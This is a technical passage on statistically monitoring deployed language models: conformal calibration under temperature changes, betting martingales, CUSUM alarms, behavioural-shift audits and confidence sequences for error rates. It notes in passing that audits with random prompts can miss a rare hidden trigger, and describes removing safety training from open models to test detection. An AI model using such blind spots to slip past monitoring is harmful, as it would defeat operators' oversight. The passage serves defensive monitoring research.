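A change in temperature can push the right answer out of the set. Suppose a model gives 10% to the right answer, 60% to a wrong one and 10% to each of three other options, and the threshold keeps every option with at least 5%. If each option is a single letter, halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so the right answer falls to 2.5% and leaves the set. On easy data sets, raising the temperature can have the same effect. If the threshold keeps only options with at least 60%, a right answer with 80% and four other options with 5% each falls to 50% when the temperature doubles. This may be why one model's coverage on DBPedia-14 averaged 22% over the four deployment temperatures under the worst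 calibration settings.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that precision and temperature can each cause such failures. These averages are weak evidence about precision because nine of the eleven other settings also differ in temperature.

A developer who knows which settings are possible can calibrate under each one and use the highest resulting threshold. On MMLU-Pro, this restored average coverage to 92% and increased the average set size only from 7.1 to 7.5 options. The increase was small because a temperature of 0.5 already needed one of the highest thresholds. The method cannot protect against an unlisted setting or a new model behind the same name, so the operator needs an alarm for those changes.

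### Betting on the ranks

The conformal proof relies on each new score being equally likely to take any rank among the scores. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews a way to test this while the scores arrive. If $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores so far, the newest one gets the p-value

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i:s_i>s_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i:s_i=s_n\}}{n}$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A small p-value means an unusually high score. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. They are also independent, because the order of the earlier scores tells nothing about where the next one will fall among them. This would fail if the monitor compared every new score with the same fixed calibration set, since all the p-values would then share its luck.

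A gambler can now bet that the p-values are not uniform. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use a simple bet that multiplies wealth by

$$1+\epsilon(p_n-0.5)$$

With $\epsilon=-1$ the gambler profits from small p-values, and with $\epsilon=1$ from large ones. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform and the average multiplier is 1, so the wealth is a martingale, called a conformal test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%.

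Vovk's review applies a more elaborate bet to a collection of 9,298 handwritten digits. In the original order, the wealth grew to about $4.7\times10^{18}$, so the digits were plainly not exchangeable. After a random shuffle, the wealth ended at 0.014.

The guarantee allows an operator to look at the wealth as often as they like, but only the p-values may influence when they stop. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) points out that it does not cover stopping rules that use the underlying observations, so an operator who reads the answers and ends the test after a strange one loses the guarantee.

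### A chance of ever being wrong, or a long wait between errors

A betting martingale keeps losing wealth while the data stay unchanged. In simulations of a million exchangeable observations, Vovk and colleagues found a median final wealth of about $10^{-1720}$. At that rate, wealth would be around $10^{-17}$ after 10,000 observations. No single bet multiplies wealth by more than 1.5, so if the model changes at that point, the martingale needs at least 98 more observations to get back to 1.

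CUSUM, a rule that Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by measuring growth from the most favourable starting point in the past. If $S_n$ is the wealth, the CUSUM statistic is

$$\gamma_n=\max_{i<n}\frac{S_n}{S_i}=\frac{S_n}{S_{n-1}}\max(\gamma_{n-1},\,1)$$

Whenever the statistic falls below 1, the next bet starts again from 1. The run below uses $\epsilon=-1$, so each multiplier is $1.5-p_n$. The model changes after the fourth answer, and the alarm threshold is 10.

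| Answer | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.52 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.32 | 3.57 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.58 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.21 | 5.99 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.10 | 8.39 |
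| 12 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 4.34 | 11.75 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at the twelfth answer, eight answers after the change. If the p-values stayed at 0.1, the plain wealth would reach 10 at the fifteenth answer. The difference would be far larger if the change came after thousands of answers.

In exchange, CUSUM has a weaker guarantee. Because it keeps restarting, it will eventually raise a false alarm, and a threshold of $c$ ensures only that the average wait for one is at least $c$ observations. The proof uses a related rule, Shiryaev–Roberts, which replaces the maximum over starting points with a sum, as if the gambler added one unit to the bet before every observation. On exchangeable data the expected value of this sum rises by exactly 1 per observation, so the sum takes at least $c$ observations on average to reach $c$. The maximum never exceeds the sum, so CUSUM cannot raise its first alarm before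 Shiryaev–Roberts does.

With 100 scored answers a day, a CUSUM threshold of 36,500 gives an average of at least a year between false alarms. If every answer after a change multiplied the statistic by 1.4, reaching that threshold would take 32 answers, compared with 14 for a threshold of 100. An operator who plans around the average can still get a false alarm much sooner. In simulations of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a threshold of a million, a quarter of the false alarms came within the first 320,000 observations.

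The choice of score can affect the delay more than the choice of rule. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the stream to red wines after 1,000 white ones. With the signed prediction error as the score, a random forest's median delay was 70 wines for the plain martingale, 68 for CUSUM and 64 for Shiryaev–Roberts, with thresholds of 100, 10,000 and a million respectively. When the score was only the size of the error, the delays rose to 222, 221 and 203. In some runs the wealth later stopped growing, because the scores used for ranking by then included those of earlier red wines, so new red wines no longer looked unusual. A monitor that misses a change early on may therefore never detect it.

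### Testing the model with chosen prompts

An auditor can avoid the uncertainties of live traffic by choosing the prompts. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to a baseline model and the current one, and score a behaviour such as toxicity in each answer between 0 and 1. If the scores for one prompt are $b$ and $b'$, the auditor's wealth changes by the factor

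$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier batches which scores are more typical of the baseline. Its output stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so the wealth cannot become negative. The number $\epsilon$ is now a tolerance for small changes. If no permitted network can separate the two models by more than $\epsilon$ on average, the expected multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^\epsilon$, which never exceeds 1. The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 20, the usual threshold for a 5% limit on false alarms.

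Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and saved ten versions of each along the way. They tested each version 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test in batches of 100. For Llama 3, the test detected the change nearly 80% of the time even in the least altered versions, and it needed fewer prompts the more a version had changed. In a translation audit, it distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger multilingual model in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. That was an easy case because the two models' average translation scores were 0.17 and 0.30.

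When the model had not changed, the measured false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but the researchers ran this check only 24 times per model. A test with a true rate of 10% would produce at most one false alarm in 24 runs about 29% of the time, so the theorem supports the 5% limit better than the experiment does. The limit applies to each comparison separately, so a regulator who starts a new test for each weekly version could expect up to 2.6 false alarms a year.

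The audit can miss a change confined to rare prompts, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. If one prompt in 10,000 sets off the new behaviour, a test of 2,000 prompts has an 18% chance of including such a prompt.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for much smaller changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They sent the model the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of its reply. These vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the test averages ten responses from each of two periods and measures the difference between the averages. It then checks whether randomly regrouping the twenty responses often produces a difference as large. In experiments on five open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices,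 compared with $332 for a test based on 100 algebra questions.

The researchers then monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At six of those providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. These figures depend on the threshold, because the test assumes a single comparison. An operator who ran it every hour for four months at the 5% level would get about 145 false alarms per service. A CUSUM rule would suit this data better. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them.

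For services that return only text, *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare samples generated from fixed prompts at different times. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The paper also proposes that developers share such samples through community-run observatories.

With a very sensitive probe, an operator can detect that something changed, but not whether coverage did. The two are only loosely connected. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's results, the same mismatch in settings lowered coverage by 26 points on MMLU-Pro and by less than one point on MobileActions.

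### Suspending a guarantee and rebuilding it

Xie proposes designing the guarantee and the alarm together. The operator computes one score per interaction, such as a conformal score or a calibration error, and uses it both to set thresholds and to watch for change. After an alarm, the operator may need to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it under the new conditions. In the meantime, the system can fall back on a simpler method, send cases to a person or switch off the affected feature. An operator who relies on adaptive conformal inference instead might only see the answer sets grow, and never withdraw the old guarantee.

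Xie does not specify how to rebuild, but earlier results suggest some of the details. The new calibration examples should come from after the alarm, because an alarm usually follows a run of high scores, and a threshold based on those scores would be too cautious if the alarm was false. By Marques's calculation, the operator would need 128 examples to keep coverage within 5 points of a 90% target. Some older data may still be usable. For retraining, Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the newest observations until it detects a break. An operator could choose calibration examples in the same way.

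Users are unprotected between the change and the alarm. Suppose coverage falls from 90% to 64%, the alarm needs 70 labelled answers to detect the drop, and the operator labels one answer in twenty. By the time the alarm sounds, users have received 1,400 answer sets, and about 500 of them lack the right answer, compared with the 140 expected at 90% coverage. The limit on false alarms does not bound this delay, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the guarantee still holds.

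### When ordinary dependence sets off the alarm

A conformal martingale tests exchangeability, and data from conversations are usually not exchangeable to begin with. Suppose ten answers about one misread contract each get a p-value of 0.1. With $\epsilon=-1$, the wealth grows by a factor of $1.4^{10}$, or about 29. That is enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level, even though the model has not changed.

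In October 2026, Han, Li and colleagues measured how overlapping data affects false alarms in *The Premise Is the Problem*, using models that forecast time series. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values used to score them. In a simulation where nothing changed, a standard conformal martingale raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh data, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when the data overlapped. Scoring only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the false-alarm guarantee for a fixed scoring rule.

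Their experiments also suggest a problem for assistants that keep learning. In another simulation with no real change, the martingale raised an alarm in all 60 runs when the forecaster was learning how noisy the data were, but in only 1 of 60 when the researchers held that estimate fixed. Learning could also hide a real change. The forecaster adapted to a lasting shift within 96 steps, while the original frozen model's errors stayed high. An operator who retrains an assistant every week could therefore monitor the scores of a frozen copy as well, though nobody has shown that the forecasting results apply to language models.

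For conversations, taking one score from each conversation serves the same purpose as spacing out forecasts. Vovk and colleagues also recommend adding observations in randomly shuffled batches. Shuffling removes patterns within a batch, such as a difference between morning and evening users, but not differences between batches. If tax questions become more common every April, the martingale may still raise an alarm even though the model hasn't changed.

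*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses such shifts with weighted p-values. As in weighted conformal prediction, scores count for more if they come from kinds of questions that have become more common. If the weights describe the shift correctly, the p-values remain uniform and the martingale built from them is not expected to grow. A second, unweighted martingale tracks only the inputs. If only the weighted martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in how questions relate to right answers. If both do, the questions may have shifted too far for weights to correct.

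When a hospital predicts sepsis, for instance, a new microbe that is especially severe in children should cause an alarm, but a modest influx of younger patients should not. The theory needs an assumption that early versions of the paper left out. Weights for free-text prompts are also hard to estimate, and weighting for a changing mix of questions does not remove the dependence between turns of one conversation. Exact weights for arbitrary dependence would require the joint distribution of all the data and a sum over every possible ordering.

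Fixed probes avoid both problems. If the tester draws prompts at random from a fixed pool and sends each in a new session, no user's behaviour can affect the scores, so an alarm points to a change in the service. The service can still make the scores depend on one another. Log probabilities may vary with server load over the day, and a provider that caches replies could return an old one after the model has changed. Probes also cannot detect a change in what users ask, which can invalidate a guarantee just as a new model can.

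An operator can run both monitors. If the probes raise an alarm, the old calibration no longer describes the system in use, and the cautious choice is to suspend that calibration. If only the live monitor raises an alarm, the cause may be new users or ordinary dependence, and the operator can check coverage directly. Labelling one answer from each of 100 randomly chosen recent conversations gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points at 90% coverage, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 64% but not to 87%.

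## What each correction assumes, promises and costs

An operator who watches a live service for changes also has to report error rates, set thresholds and decide when to stop a failing run. No single correction covers all these tasks. Each one corrects for a particular violation of independence and assumes some other kind of independence or stability.

| Correction | Breach repaired | What must still hold | Promise | Labels needed | Usual price |
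|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard errors | Repeated runs, related questions | Independent groups, preferably dozens | Average error rate at one planned sample size | Every sampled answer | Wider interval |
| Betting tests and confidence sequences | Looking early and stopping | A known limit on the conditional mean under the null hypothesis | All times | Every outcome tested (none for voting) | More samples |
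| Fresh test set | Choosing a prompt by its score | Independent questions that played no part in the search | Average error rate of the chosen prompt | A new set of questions | More questions |
| Worst-step calibration | Dependence between turns | Exchangeable conversations | One trajectory | Every turn of each calibration conversation | Larger answer sets |
| Likelihood-ratio weights | Known change in the mix of questions | Independent examples, unchanged link from question to answer | One query | Old examples, plus the ratio | Less stable threshold |
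| Calibrated alarm for agent runs | Repeated checks of one run | Comparable, independent successful runs | False alarm rate per successful run | Outcomes of past runs | Missed failures |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Drift and feedback of any kind | Nothing | Long-run average | The right answer after every round | Sets that may grow to include everything |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Feedback and retraining | Limited drift, stricter thresholds never riskier | All times, with an allowance | A verdict on every draft, or on a random sample | Withheld answers |
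| Conformal test martingale | Unnoticed change | Exchangeable scores before the change | Few false alarms, no limit on delay | A score per observation, often with a label | Delay |

A stronger guarantee requires a higher threshold, even when the data are ideal. With 1,000 i.i.d. calibration examples and a 90% target, moving from average coverage to coverage that holds with 95% probability for the particular calibration set raised the threshold from the 901st smallest score to about the 916th. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) considers a developer who keeps adding examples and wants all the resulting thresholds to be valid simultaneously. At the same 95% probability, the paper's formula sets the threshold at the 936th score, and with fewer than 66 examples it returns every possible answer.

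### One thousand answers, checked three ways

Suppose an operator checks 200 conversations of five answers each and finds 60 errors among the 1,000 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.75 percentage points and the 95% interval for the error rate would be 4.5% to 7.5%.

Errors in the same conversation tend to be correlated. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1+4\times0.3=2.2$, so the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.2}\approx1.48$, to 1.11 points. The interval becomes 3.8% to 8.2%.

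That interval is valid for one look, after a number of conversations chosen beforehand. An operator who recalculates it after every conversation, and may stop at any of them, needs a larger critical value than 1.96. One can find it with a gambler who spreads her money over many stakes. Let $S$ be the sum of the deviations of the conversations' error rates from their true mean, and $v$ the variance of that sum. For normally distributed data, a gambler with stake $\lambda$ has wealth $e^{\lambda S-\lambda^2v/2}$, which is a martingale. If she draws her stakes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/r$, her total wealth is

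$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{v+r}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{S^2}{2(v+r)}\Big)$$

By Ville's inequality, this stays below $1/\alpha$ forever with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Solving for $S$ gives the boundary that Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, call the two-sided normal mixture:

$$|S|<\sqrt{(v+r)\,\ln\frac{v+r}{\alpha^2r}}$$

Dividing the right-hand side by $\sqrt v$ gives the critical value $c$ that replaces 1.96. It depends on $v/r$, so the choice of $r$ determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest. At that size, $c$ solves

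$$c^2-\ln c^2=1+2\ln\frac1\alpha$$

For $\alpha=0.05$ the solution is $c\approx3.04$, which is 1.55 times 1.96. An operator who tuned the interval for 200 conversations therefore gets 6% plus or minus 3.4 points, or 2.6% to 9.4%.

Together the two corrections more than double the width. The operator would need $2.2\times2.4\approx5.3$ times as much data, or about 1,055 conversations, to recover the margin of ±1.5 points that the simple formula seemed to give. In return, the operator may stop early if the answer becomes clear.

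Tuning for the wrong size has a fairly small effect on the critical value, which is 3.6 at 100 times the planned size and 3.8 at a tenth of it. But the operator must choose $r$ in advance. The same issue arises in *conjoint* experiments, which are surveys that vary several features of a choice at once. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) warns that choosing the tuning parameter in response to the data invalidates the guarantee.

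All three intervals are large-sample approximations, because error rates are not normally distributed and the operator has to estimate their variance. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) proves that the formula with an estimated variance approaches an exact confidence sequence as data accumulate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) extends this to clustered standard errors, with an update after each completed cluster. For 200 conversations, Lindon's critical value is 3.07, which gives the same interval to one decimal place. With that tuning, the method gives no finite interval before the 15th conversation.

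Lindon's proof requires i.i.d. clusters, and its limit on false alarms applies when monitoring starts after many clusters, so an operator who watches from the 15th conversation has no proven 5% limit. Updating only after conversations finish can also mislead, because if errors make conversations longer, those finished at any given moment have fewer errors than average. The operator should therefore add conversations in the order they began.

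### What the interval covers when the error rate moves

If the provider updates the model halfway through, there is no single error rate to estimate. Let $Y_i$ be the share of wrong answers in conversation $i$, and $H_{i-1}$ now the history before that conversation. The quantity that a confidence sequence can still cover is

$$\bar p_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}E(Y_i\mid H_{i-1})$$

This is the average, over past conversations, of the error rate expected just before each one began. Howard and colleagues note that their set-up requires neither independence nor a common mean. Each deviation $Y_i-E(Y_i\mid H_{i-1})$ has mean zero given the past, however the model and its users have changed, so the sum of the deviations is a martingale.

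Suppose the error rate was 4% in the first 150 conversations and 12% in the last 50. The average over all 200 is 6%, so an interval of 2.6% to 9.4% for the average is correct. But the next answer has a 12% chance of being wrong if nothing else changes. To draw any conclusion about the next answer, the operator has to assume that the near future resembles some part of the past.

The history also includes questions prompted by earlier answers. The average therefore describes the conversations that took place, and a different model might have led users to ask easier or harder questions.

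The large-sample version of this result, from Waudby-Smith and colleagues, requires that the total conditional variance keep growing, that extreme observations be rare enough, and that the operator have a consistent estimate of the average conditional variance. It applies to a sequence of averages, one per conversation. When every conversation has five answers, this gives the same error rate as counting answers. When lengths vary, a two-turn exchange counts as much as a forty-turn one, and the operator has to decide whether an error rate that weights conversations equally is the one they want.

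Khosravi and Huo argue that an operator cannot run a sequential test on a changing model's released answers after the fact, because a test calibrated on old scores does not carry over to the updated model. Their objection to reusing old thresholds is sound, but it does not apply to a confidence sequence for past error rates, which is computed from the verdicts and uses no old scores. Such a sequence gives no guarantee about the model's next version.

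### Whether a long-run average is enough

Khosravi and Huo reject long-run averages for their hospital because good months cannot undo an early cluster of faults. Adaptive conformal inference allows such clusters, but it is the only method in the table that assumes nothing about the data.

The choice of guarantee depends on how the harm from misses adds up. If each miss takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, a guarantee on the long-run average directly limits the total time lost. If a cluster of misses would breach a contract, the operator needs a limit that holds at all times.

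Neither promise protects much against a single disastrous error. A 5% limit that holds at every moment still allows 50 faulty answers in 1,000. An operator who can't tolerate even one disastrous error needs a much lower limit, which takes a lot of data to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 independent answers with no errors. Continuous monitoring doesn't increase this number. A gambler who stakes everything against a rate of 0.1% reaches 20 units after the same 2,995 correct answers, but she loses it all at the first error. A check before release is probably more useful against such errors than any of the guarantees.

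Some errors are also harder to reverse than others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* contrasts opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. Two runs that are equally likely to fail may therefore call for different responses, so even a perfectly calibrated failure probability is not enough to decide when a person should step in. The method of Hultberg and colleagues lets an operator give errors different losses between 0 and 1 and control the average loss, but someone still has to choose those losses.

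### What whole conversations cost

Calibrating on whole conversations reduces 1,000 scored answers to 200 calibration examples, but the 1,000 answers were never independent, and the valid alternatives do not make better use of them. For a 90% target, worst-step calibration sets its threshold at the 181st smallest of the 200 conversations' worst scores, which leaves 19 above it. Dividing the error budget over five turns requires 98% coverage at each turn, so each turn's threshold is the 197th smallest of that turn's 200 scores, with only three above it. Dividing the budget therefore needs just as many conversations and relies more heavily on a few extreme ones.

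Another option is to model the chain of steps and estimate each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. In long tasks, the number of error-free runs available for estimating the later steps quickly becomes small. If the chance of success is 90% at every step, about 131 of 200 runs reach the fifth step without an error, but only about 27 reach the twentieth. The survey on agents concludes that calibrating on whole trajectories may be better when there are enough labelled runs.

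Labelling is the larger burden, because worst-step calibration needs the right answer at every turn. One verdict per run would take much less work, but if it covers only the final answer, it can miss earlier failures. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) splits the risk of an accepted run into failures visible in the final answer and failures hidden behind an answer that looks acceptable. If 4% of all runs end in a visibly wrong answer that the system accepts, and another 5% end in an accepted answer that looks fine but relies on a failed tool call, calibration on final answers controls only the 4%.

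Whether the hidden 5% matters depends on the task. A correct answer reached through a failed search may be harmless in a quiz but unacceptable in a legal brief that cites its sources. Whole-trajectory labels are worth collecting for tasks like the brief, and whenever later steps depend on earlier ones without a person checking in between. If someone checks every turn, separate guarantees for each turn may be enough.

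### Exact guarantees and approximate models

For the example of 1,000 answers, an exact binomial interval runs from 4.6% to 7.7%. It is exact only if the answers are independent, so it is as misleading here as the simple formula.

Another exact interval makes no assumption about how conversations depend on each other. A conversation's error rate lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1/4. Using that limit in the normal mixture boundary gives an interval that is valid at every sample size. For 200 conversations, it extends 10.7 points on either side of the estimate, or from 0% to 16.7%. An operator could use the approximate interval of 2.6% to 9.4% to show that the average error rate is below 10%, but could not use this one.

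Exact methods that estimate the variance from the data eventually give narrower intervals than the method that uses only the range. An explicit formula of this kind from Howard and colleagues gives about 12 points on either side at 200 conversations and, with the same variance, 3.7 points at 1,000. At 1,000 conversations, the range-only interval gives 4.8 points and the large-sample interval 1.5. Other betting methods may narrow the gap, but an operator with a few hundred conversations will usually have to choose between an interval narrow enough to be useful and one with a proven guarantee.

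Sadhuka and colleagues mention that one can get exact evidence from estimated density ratios by assuming that a verifier's scores are i.i.d. across the steps of a run. That assumption looks hard to justify for most agents, because all the steps share one task and later steps build on earlier ones. Their calibrated threshold doesn't require it.

Exact methods are therefore most useful where the operator can make their assumptions true, by choosing at random which answers to check or by shuffling a fixed pool before splitting it. Nobody can make customers independent of each other, so for customer data an approximate interval that groups answers realistically is better evidence than an exact one that treats every answer as independent.

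### Which corrections work together

Some corrections can be combined without new theory. Taking the worst score from each conversation reduces its dependent answers to one number, and the formula of Hultberg and colleagues then applies to those numbers as the calibration set grows, provided the conversations are i.i.d. When several guarantees are used together, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. If an operator reports a 95% confidence sequence, uses a threshold that is valid with 95% probability and runs an alarm with a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, all three guarantees hold together with probability at least 89%.

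*ToolChain-CRC* calibrates a risk score for the whole run, gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones, and adds an alarm that can stop a run early. The basic guarantee allows any dependence within a run but requires the runs to be exchangeable. The extension to drift assumes that risk changes smoothly as the runs change. The method limits the share of all runs that the system accepts but that fail, not the selective risk in the hospital's contract.

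Asking for separate guarantees on several topics makes the intervals wider. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one pooled confidence sequence with $J$ simultaneous local ones that the analyst adds up to get an overall interval. If the groups are equally large and equally variable, adding up the local sequences makes the overall interval at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide as pooling does. If the 200 conversations covered four topics equally, the margin of 3.4 points on either side would grow to about 7.8, both for each topic and for the total. Pooling is therefore better for an operator who needs only the overall rate.

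Other combinations interfere with each other. Adaptive conformal inference pushes the miss rate back towards its target after a change, so an alarm that monitors misses may register about 10% both before and after the change. It should monitor the underlying scores instead. Interventions can also interfere with later guarantees. *Consilience* (2026), a method that controls the messages models in a group send each other, calibrates its decisions separately for each round. If it replaces a message in round two, round three may no longer resemble the calibration discussions, so the later guarantee also has to assume that the scores are still exchangeable. Recording the calibration runs with the interventions switched on makes that assumption more plausible, as with the robots that asked for help.

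The corrections for turns do not account for dependence between conversations. If the 200 conversations came from 40 customers with five each, and the error rates of conversations from the same customer had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect for conversations would be 1.4 and the interval would widen again, to between 2.0% and 10.0%. Grouping by customer accounts for this dependence, but not for a faulty update that affects every customer on the same day.

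All of these combinations also depend on labels that arrive late or not at all. Li points out that nobody can observe a trajectory's miscoverage while the agent is running, because that would require the right answer at each step. The operator can see only substitutes, such as how often an answer set contains more than one option. Those sets may stay small even as the model makes more confident errors, and a rule that sends large sets to a person would then send fewer cases when more needed checking.
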